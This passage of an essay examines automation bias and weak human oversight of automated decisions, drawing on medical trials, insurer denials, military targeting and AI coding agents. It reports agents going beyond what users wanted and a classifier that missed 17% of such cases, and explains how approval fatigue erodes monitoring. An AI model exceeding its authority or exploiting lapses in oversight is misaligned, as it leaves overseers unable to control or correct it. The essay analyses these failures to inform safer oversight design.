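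A pilot study from July 2026 did include that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how a University of Nottingham team had ten readers judge mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final test set contained 60 cases. The median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% for cancers the tool had missed. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases where the tool had marked something harmless, up from 21% unaided.

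So the readers resisted the tool's false alarms but went along with it when it flagged nothing. That is a bad sign for systems that give orders, because some of the trouble comes from orders the system never gives, as at Andon Market.

The Nottingham team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the tool (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it), and each fixation was slightly shorter. These differences are small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in detection, which suggests that much of the fall came from how readers judged what they saw. However, ten readers and 14 cancers are too few to be sure. Everyone also did the unaided round first, so something else about the second round might have contributed.

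Experience seems to protect people in some tasks and not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, including some scans that the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Thirty readings per group is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune to the AI's mistakes, and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were far from immune. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a later study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

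Randomised trials give firmer evidence about cause because they assign the bad advice by chance. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for one such trial, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

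Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its advice was probably larger than the average. The physicians knew that the system could be wrong, had learned how to check it and did not have to use it.

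The trial shows that bad advice leads to worse diagnoses than good advice does. Since both groups had advice available, it does not show how either would have done without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* addresses this with a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy from its baseline, while correct ones greatly improved the chance of an accurate decision. Together, the two results suggest that people who readily follow a system's good advice will tend to follow its bad advice as well.

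*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of whether warnings help physicians notice errors. 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups saw the errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. This fits the idea that people detect errors better when they know where a system is likely to fail, which they cannot learn from an overall accuracy figure alone. But the trial cannot show how much each part of the warning helped, and the traffic light could mislead when all the models make the same mistake.

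Errors were much more common in all these experiments than a hospital would tolerate. The trials planted errors in three of six cases, and the main mammography set had them in 12 of 40 suggestions. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change their threshold when cancers make up more of their reading list. Something similar may happen with errors. If so, a nurse who sees one wrong order in 50 would be less suspicious than the people in these experiments. She would still carry out fewer wrong orders overall, because she would receive fewer.

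The doctors in the experiments were also free to disregard the computer's advice, and none of the trials compared a suggestion with an order. An order is very unlikely to make people better at spotting errors, and it seems likely to make them demand more proof before refusing, but this is an inference from how organisations work.

### When reasons increase trust

Adding reasons to the orders may help the subordinate by giving her something to check. It may also make the orders more persuasive, and there is evidence that this happens.

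*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone. Others received a yes-or-no recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and a third group also received an explanation and signs of how uncertain the AI was. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people given a recommendation required less evidence to declare a theme present than people working alone. Their criterion was 0.19 lower with the recommendation only, and 0.34 lower when it came with an explanation.

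Another group explored the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation. Their criterion stayed close to that of people working alone. They also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

The explanations seem to have made people more willing to say that a theme was present, but no better at telling when one was. This is indirect evidence of deference, because the criterion here concerns seeing a theme rather than agreeing with the computer. The people working alone were also very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower criterion was not obviously worse. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift, but their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of the task, which is a weak basis for predictions about experienced nurses.

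Weak evidence from medicine suggests the same. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis before seeing a language model's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 7 to almost 7,000.

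Explanations can also have the opposite effect, at least on machines, and lead an overseer to reject correct recommendations. Chen and colleagues had five language models act as overseers, accepting or rejecting another assistant's restaurant recommendations. The evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, and the overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong ones on average, even when the explanation falsely claimed that the assistant had checked the point at issue. But more elaborate explanations made some overseers reject more of the correct recommendations, and the worst affected went from rejecting 58% of them to rejecting 96%. In many of these mistaken rejections, the overseer said it could not tell which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Labelling the evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, and two of the five models hardly changed.

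Because nurses are not language models, the comparison is weak evidence of how a nurse would react to a long explanation. It does show that a checker can find nearly every error when it has the contrary evidence. The nurse with the mistyped result is in a much worse position. If the explanation on the screen is that the program raised the dose because today's blood result is so low, it accurately describes the program's reasoning. A nurse who remembers yesterday's result can see at once that something is wrong. If she has nothing to compare today's result with, the explanation will probably reassure her, because the dose now seems justified.

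### Losing the skill

The calculations above treat a nurse's sensitivity as fixed, but years of working with a system may reduce it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central one: the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to intervene when it matters most. People maintain their skills mostly by handling ordinary cases. Automation takes over those cases and leaves people the rare and difficult ones, so they need more skill than before but get less practice.

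Under a commanding system, the loss of skill would be uneven. A nurse who still gives injections every day would stay good at giving them. But because she no longer works out doses, she would lose some of her sense of what a normal dose looks like, which she needs to spot an abnormal one. Her managers might not notice the decline, since she would still give injections competently even when the dose was wrong.

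The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and the 19 doctors who carried out the procedures had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards.

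HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 for the difference of 6 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the true figure could be quite small. The fall persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

This observational study cannot show that AI caused the fall. All four centres introduced it at about the same time, so other changes that winter, such as in the mix of patients or the workload, could have contributed. The lower detection rate also does not prove that anyone had lost a skill. The study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, which is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to a prompt and looked less carefully without one. That would be just as bad for a patient whose adenoma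 was missed, though it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves while a person supervises and approves. Their claim, in a paper from August 2026, is that "oversight degrades the overseer." Someone who spends her days approving an agent's plans does less of the underlying work, gathers less evidence of her own and loses track of what the agent is doing. She then falls back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. (Fatigue from constant approvals makes this worse.)

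This is a position paper with no new experiment, and its slogan is stronger than its evidence. The colonoscopists used an aid while doing the work themselves, which is different from supervising an agent. For agents, the paper relies on programmers' own reports and on early studies. Still, it makes a good case that the risk is serious enough to measure.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The point about speed seems stronger. A nurse may learn over several years which mistakes a dosing program makes, but much of that knowledge could become useless when the hospital installs a new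 version.

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if tired or inattentive people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training may favour confident, easily skimmed output over output that invites scrutiny. They present this as a possibility that no one has fully observed. If they are right, a commanding system trained this way would tend to make the mistakes that people miss, and the nurse's hit rate could fall below 60% even if she was as skilled and attentive as before.

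People who learn a job alongside the system may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues regard this as especially worrying, because someone needs to know a task well before she can take it over from a machine. A nurse who set doses herself before the ward got the computer may still feel uneasy about one that is four times too high. A new colleague who has only read doses off the screen would have to learn what is normal from the same program she is supposed to check.

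## Having time to refuse

A nurse might need twenty minutes to call the laboratory about a suspicious blood result. If the patient needs the drug within five, she has to decide without the answer. If the dose can wait until midnight but she has sixty other orders to get through before then, she may never make the call. The two problems need different remedies. Another half hour would solve the first, but a second nurse would hardly help, because two people can't make one phone call twice as fast. A second nurse would help a great deal with the long queue, whereas postponing the work wouldn't, because another sixty orders will arrive tomorrow.

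The EDPS warns that human oversight can help an automated system handle an unexpected situation only if the operator has "sufficient time to react". Pilots who receive an order from a collision-avoidance system have only seconds, too little time to check much. Designers can plan for such obvious deadlines. A long queue of orders can also leave people too little time to check each one, but this is easier to overlook because any single order could have waited.

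### Petrov's five minutes

Stanislav Petrov had a short deadline and only one question to answer, which was whether a missile warning was real. On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet lieutenant colonel was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the American Midwest to the Soviet Union, so the Soviet leadership would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov's duty was to pass warnings on, but after about five minutes he reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

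He had no proof, and he later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. But his reasons were things he already knew or could learn at a glance. His training had led him to expect a massive American first strike, so five missiles made no sense to him. As an engineer, he knew the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radar showed nothing, although it might not yet have been able to detect a missile. The nurse who remembers yesterday's blood result can likewise doubt today's dose in a second or two, without calling anyone.

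Petrov's job also gave his opinion weight. The computer had raised an alarm, not ordered him to launch anything, and his superiors relied on him to tell them whether to believe it. He could give it his full attention because he did not have hundreds of other alarms to deal with.

The incident, which people often cite, proves that a human being can stop a machine's mistake from becoming a catastrophe, but it is very poor evidence of how often that would happen. Even if duty officers caught only one false alarm in 20, there would have been a 5% chance of catching that night's. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, and would have made a disastrous mistake during a real attack.

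Petrov himself did not think that the Soviet arrangements were reliable. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he believed that any of them would have reported an attack. If so, the outcome depended on the duty roster. (Nobody knows what his superiors would have done with such a report. They might have doubted it too.)

### Thirty-six seconds a case

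Suppose a government office uses a computer to decide benefit claims and employs five people to check the decisions before they take effect. Each works six hours a day, which gives them 30 hours in total. If the computer decides 3,000 cases a day, they have 36 seconds for each. A proper check, in which somebody opens the file and compares it with the decision, takes four minutes, so the five can check 450 cases a day, or 15%.

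In general, if *S* people each have *h* hours, and each of *N* cases takes *t* hours to check, the share they can check is *Sh*/*Nt*, up to a maximum of 100%. A computer that produces more cases raises *N* but leaves *S*, *h* and *t* unchanged. The table shows what happens when the office buys a computer that decides twice as many cases.

| Cases a day | Staff | Time for a proper check | Seconds available per case | Share properly checked |
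|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5 | 4 minutes | 36 | 15% |
| 6,000 | 5 | 4 minutes | 18 | 7.5% |
| 6,000 | 10 | 4 minutes | 36 | 15% |
| 6,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 18 | 15% |
| 3,000 | 34 | 4 minutes | 245 | 100% |

To keep checking 15%, the office must double its staff or halve the time each check takes. To check everything, even at the old volume, it would need 34 people, 29 more than it has. Many organisations buy such a system to save on staff, so they are unlikely to hire that many.

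The five can either check some cases properly or glance at them all. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 daily decisions, or 2%, are wrong. If staff properly check a random 450 cases, they will see about nine errors, and if they spot 60% of those, they will stop about five. If they glance at all 3,000 and spot 5% of the errors, they will stop three. Glancing is better only if a 36-second look catches more than 9% of the errors, which it might if the errors are glaring. But managers have a reason to prefer glancing even when it catches less, because they can then say that a person reviewed every decision, rather than admit that nobody looked at 85% of them.

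When the computer's output doubles to 6,000 decisions a day, the staff, who check 450 of them, still stop about five errors, while the number that get through rises from about 55 to about 115. Claimants would be better off if only 1% of the decisions were wrong, but the staff would catch fewer errors. There would again be 60 errors a day, spread over twice as many cases, so the staff would stop about three.

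Staff could do better by picking the cases most likely to be wrong, but those are hard to identify. The computer's own confidence is the obvious guide, but errors like the mistyped blood result don't lower it.

Cases that nobody has checked must either wait or go through. If they wait, the office gains little speed from its fast computer. The EDPS quotes a warning from Crootof and colleagues (2023) that combining a person and a machine can produce the worst of both, with "human slowness" blocking the machine's speed.

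### Cigna's denials

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a computer system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to an investigation that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published in 2023. Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged the claims that didn't match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

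That comes to about 100 hours of work. At four minutes a claim, it would have been 20,000 hours. The scorecards Cigna used to track its doctors allow another estimate, which doesn't depend on the 1.2 seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had spent six hours of every working day on these claims alone, she would have had about seven seconds for each.

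No deadline forced this pace, because the patients had already had their tests and only the bills remained. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors. Before PXDX, processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims. Once a denial cost almost nothing, the company could refuse the kinds of claims it used to pay. The long queue in the benefits office makes the checks short, but Cigna's short checks also gave it a reason to lengthen the queue. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list and estimated that this would lead it to turn down more than 17,800 extra claims a year.

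Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, which former Cigna doctors said were counts of denials. Many of the denials may have been correct, since Muney said the list was meant to catch unneeded or harmful care. ProPublica did not report an error rate.

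Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after the company refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Van Terheyden got a proper review only because he had the knowledge and patience to insist on it.

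Two other members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued Cigna in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they accused the company of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to continue. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

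### Twenty seconds for a name

A proper check matters most when the decision is whether to kill someone. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served during the war in Gaza. They described an AI-based program called Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war to use Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

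The officers said that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were errors. Checking the target's sex could not have caught most of these, because a man with no connection to any armed group would pass. The 10% figure is uncertain. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that it comes from the officers' account of an internal assessment, which nobody independent has audited.

A lack of time may not explain why the officer spent only 20 seconds on each name. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes the same officer as doing "dozens of them every day". Checking sixty names would take 20 minutes at 20 seconds each, and four hours at four minutes each, which would still fit into a shift. The officer may have had a lot of other work, or perhaps nobody expected a longer check. But according to The Conversation, another intelligence source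 told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

There was pressure for more targets. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fierce critique of the war, retells an exchange from about 48 hours after it began. The chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014.

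Some in the army had wanted to remove this limit for years. Abraham quotes a 2021 book in which an Israeli intelligence commander proposed a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. That year the army used Habsora, a system that suggests buildings and other objects as possible targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former military chief, said the army had gone from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. These figures count proposed targets, not strikes. To give each target as much human attention as before, the army would have needed 730 times as many analyst hours.

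The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the officers' account. In its reply to the Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack," and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) added that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. The IDF did not say in either statement how long an analyst spends on a name.

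*NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Szor, revived the dispute in September 2026. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports that the film uses conversations with 24 anonymous whistleblowers, and that the army objected that it could not verify who they were. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* summarises the army's full response, which said that most of the interviewees were describing only the early, intelligence stages of the process, and that legal advisers and commanders were involved later.

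If the army is right about that, a strike received more than 20 seconds of human attention. But a lawyer who spends an hour estimating how many neighbours a bomb would kill has not checked whether its intended target is a militant. The later stages could make up for a hasty identification only if someone checked it again. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since the army mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the army's systems.

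### Agents that ask for permission

A single person at a desk can face the same sort of queue when using an AI agent. A programming agent, for example, may stop to ask for its user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. A long task can involve many of these approval gates. Mitchell and colleagues describe the resulting "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

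A user can read an agent's request quickly, but to judge it they may need to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done, which tools it is using and what instructions it has given those tools. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents generate this material faster than people can review it and scatter it across components that may change or disappear. Rules for overseers specify what they must be able to understand and approve, but rarely address whether they can do this for every decision.

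Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reported that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the permission requests they saw. That rate alone doesn't show whether they approved requests without checking them. The careful nurse in the earlier example, who catches 60% of the wrong orders, approves 94% of the orders she receives, and someone who rejected 7% of requests at random would have the same approval rate as Anthropic's users. Better evidence would be how long people spend on each request, or how many they approve that they should have refused.

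In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to step in when something looks wrong rather than approve each step. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, provided that they are watching. The comparison does not prove that individuals changed their habits, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

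Developers have responded mainly by asking users for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections so that it can work inside those limits without asking permission. The company said this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. The same cut would leave the benefits office with 480 cases a day instead of 3,000, and 225 seconds for each, which is nearly enough for a proper check. But asking less often works only if the actions that no longer need approval are harmless, and if users spend the time they save on the requests that remain.

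Anthropic's "auto mode" of March 2026, the source of the 93% figure, uses a second AI model that checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user need not approve each one. In the company's tests, this model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. That is much better than turning approval requests off, which leaves no check at all. Anthropic did not recommend auto mode as a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

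Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction at strategic points, so that users stop and think, and want employers to rotate overseers before they tire. Developers can add this friction and still send users fewer requests. A user who gets five requests a day might reasonably spend several minutes on each, but nobody will do that for 200 a day.

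## Being free and willing to refuse

A nurse who has had time to check an order, and thinks it is probably wrong, may still carry it out. Refusing could bring an argument, a form to fill in or a mark on her record, and she might turn out to be mistaken. A simple rule weighs these costs against the harm she hopes to prevent. She refuses when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *K*

Here *p* is the chance, as she sees it, that the order is wrong. *H*, which stood for her hit rate in an earlier formula, is now the weight she gives to preventing the harm. *L* is her loss from a false refusal, such as having to answer for delaying a drug that the patient needed. *K* is the penalty for any refusal, right or wrong.

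If *H* is 100, *L* is 20 and refusing carries no penalty, she refuses whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 17%. A penalty *K* of 40 raises the threshold to 50%, so she refuses only orders that she thinks are more likely wrong than right. In general, the threshold is (*L* + *K*)/(*H* + *L*). Once *K* is as large as *H*, the threshold reaches 100%, and she will carry out an order even if she is certain that it is wrong.

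Because wrong orders are rare, raising the threshold from 17% to 50% has a large effect. A nurse with a *d′* of 1.9 who receives 20 wrong orders in every 1,000, applies the rule exactly and faces no penalty would refuse about 8 of the wrong orders and 15 of the right ones. With a penalty of 40, she would refuse about 3 wrong orders and 1 right one. The penalty therefore lets through five more wrong doses to avoid 14 false refusals. By her own weights, the extra wrong doses count for 500 and the avoided refusals for only 280. Her managers might still be pleased, since most of her refusals would now be justified, whereas most were mistakes before.

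People don't calculate this formula when deciding whether to refuse, but it helps show what an employer can change. Freedom to refuse depends mostly on a low *K*, which the employer largely sets, although legal protection for people who override a system can also lower it. Willingness to refuse depends more on *p* and *H*. *H* comes partly from the nurse's concern for the patient and partly from what would happen to her if she gave a wrong dose. If "the computer told me to" is a good enough excuse, *H* falls and she needs stronger evidence before she objects.

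### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, frontline staff interviewed each person at the computer, which scored every entry from 0 to 8 and chose a profile from the result. The questions left little room for individual circumstances. The one about the main obstacle to returning to work, for example, had 22 fixed answers, according to Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*. A third of the unemployed were put in the third profile. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put there, which reduced their chances of getting help.

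Staff could change the computer's choice, but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Yet AlgorithmWatch reports that, in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. Panoptykon's explanations for why staff rarely intervened included a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

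The first two explanations raise *K*, and the third lowers *p*. A clerk who thinks badly of the system in general still has no reason to change Mrs Kowalska's result unless he is confident that her profile is wrong. The figure may also leave out some quiet resistance. Staff entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who wanted a different profile for somebody could have picked a different answer, leaving no override to count.

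Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the job centres' system to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that an act of parliament should have specified what data it could use. The government later scrapped the system.

### A target of one per cent

An employer can set a target that penalises refusal without forbidding it. nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet. The investigation claimed that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the program projected.

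One percent of a projected 20-day stay is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee would miss it by adding even one day. If it applied to her average, she could extend some stays, because 100 such patients would give her 20 extra days to divide among them. But the penalty for siding with a patient would then depend on how many others she had already sided with, and very little on whether this patient could climb his own stairs. She could also make up for one long stay by ending another early.

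UnitedHealth denies that the program decides anything. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, quotes a spokesperson as saying the company uses the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan terms. Both accounts could be true, but if STAT is right about the target, the guide worked much like an order.

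The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract, according to *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*, also from Becker's.

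Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that a magistrate judge granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories in March 2026. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence concerning premiums. None of these rulings settles whether the allegations are true. The documents would be most useful if they showed what happened to employees who missed the target, because a goal that nobody enforced would have a *K* close to zero.

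### Explaining only the refusals

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next step in a case. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials that refer to recommendations on matters including deportation and the conditions of immigration bail. The group says officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it.

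Even a small nuisance, such as having to write a few lines of explanation, can have a large effect on people who don't feel strongly about the outcome. If writing those lines has a *K* of 4, the nurse's threshold rises only from 17% to 20%. But an official who will never meet the person in the file may give the harm a weight of 10 instead of 100. If *L* is also ten times smaller, at 2, the same few lines raise the threshold from 17% to 50%. The nuisance also adds up over a day's files.

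The ICO (the UK's data protection regulator) quotes the Home Office as saying that IPIC only provides recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one and accepts or rejects it, and that there are no targets for either. Having no targets removes the kind of pressure alleged at naviHealth, but rejecting a recommendation still takes extra work. Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the group claims that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

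The Home Office can learn what the tool gets wrong by asking officials why they reject its recommendations. But it apparently doesn't ask why they accept them, so an official can accept every recommendation without explanation, and nobody learns whether he had a reason.

### Milgram's volunteers

Penalties can't explain all obedience, because people also obey when refusing would have almost no consequences for them. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who published his first experiment in 1963. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how he brought 40 men, aged 20 to 50, to Yale University, one at a time, and gave each the role of "teacher" in what he called a study of learning. An experimenter told the teacher to give a "learner" an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The learner worked for Milgram, and the shocks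 were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used stock phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. They could have left at any point and kept their fee.

In a later version, the experimenter gave his first instructions in person, then left and gave the rest by telephone. Only 9 of 40 people obeyed to the end. Some of the others gave weaker shocks than he had ordered but told him they were raising the voltage. Dolinski, a Polish psychologist, confirmed the general pattern in 2024 with four groups of 40 people. The experimenter's presence in the room made people more obedient, and the learner's presence made them less so.

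When a nurse gets an order on a screen, nobody is standing next to her, just as with an order by telephone, and she can see the patient. On this evidence, she should find it easier to refuse than Milgram's first volunteers did. But the experimenter on the telephone could not see which switches the volunteers pressed, so some of them quietly disobeyed. The nurse could not do the same if hospital software recorded every dose, because the record would show that she had given half of what it ordered.

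Psychologists still disagree about why the men went on. Milgram suggested that obedience might be a deep-rooted tendency that overrides people's moral training, in which case almost anything that looks like an authority, including a screen, might trigger it. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue instead that the volunteers identified with science and carried on because they believed in the research. If they are right, people will obey a machine only when they believe in its purpose. That would be a weak safeguard in a hospital, because most nurses presumably believe in giving patients the right dose.

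### Orders from robots

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) describes a shortened version of Milgram's experiment with a robot giving the orders. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports the details. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. The shock generator had only ten buttons, because ethical rules now limit the supposed shock to 150 volts. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten. The two who refused the robot stopped at the eighth button, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth.

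This is good evidence that a robot can get people to hurt someone, or at least to do what they believe is hurting someone, but poor evidence that people obey robots as much as they obey professors. With 18 out of 20 people obeying each, the true rate for either could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. A difference between the two would also be hard to detect when nearly everyone obeys both.

Participants did obey a robot less than a person when the work was boring. SWPS University, where the researchers work, describes a later experiment in which participants changed the extensions of computer files, one after another. A humanoid robot called Pepper supervised some of them and a person supervised the rest. The supervisor encouraged any participant who paused for more than ten seconds. The obedience rate was 63% under the robot and 75% under the person. Participants also changed fewer files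 for the robot, an average of 224 compared with 355 for the person.

So people may partly disobey a machine just by working slowly. That would matter in a warehouse, but it offers little protection against a wrong dose, which does the same harm even if the nurse gives it reluctantly.

### Unethical instructions at work

Neither robot had any power over the participants' careers. Four experiments published in 2023, with a total of 1,701 participants, more closely resembled a workplace. In the first, participants played a human resources officer at a company that needed to cut salaries. Some had a human supervisor called Alex Davie, and others had an AI supervisor called CompNet. Participants were told that the supervisor would evaluate their performance and influence their pay and promotion.

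Each participant proposed a pay cut for an employee with a two-year-old child. The supervisor then told them to cut this employee's pay by $4,151, more than the average, saying that single parents take more days off. The participant made a second recommendation, and the researchers measured how far it had moved from the first figure towards the supervisor's.

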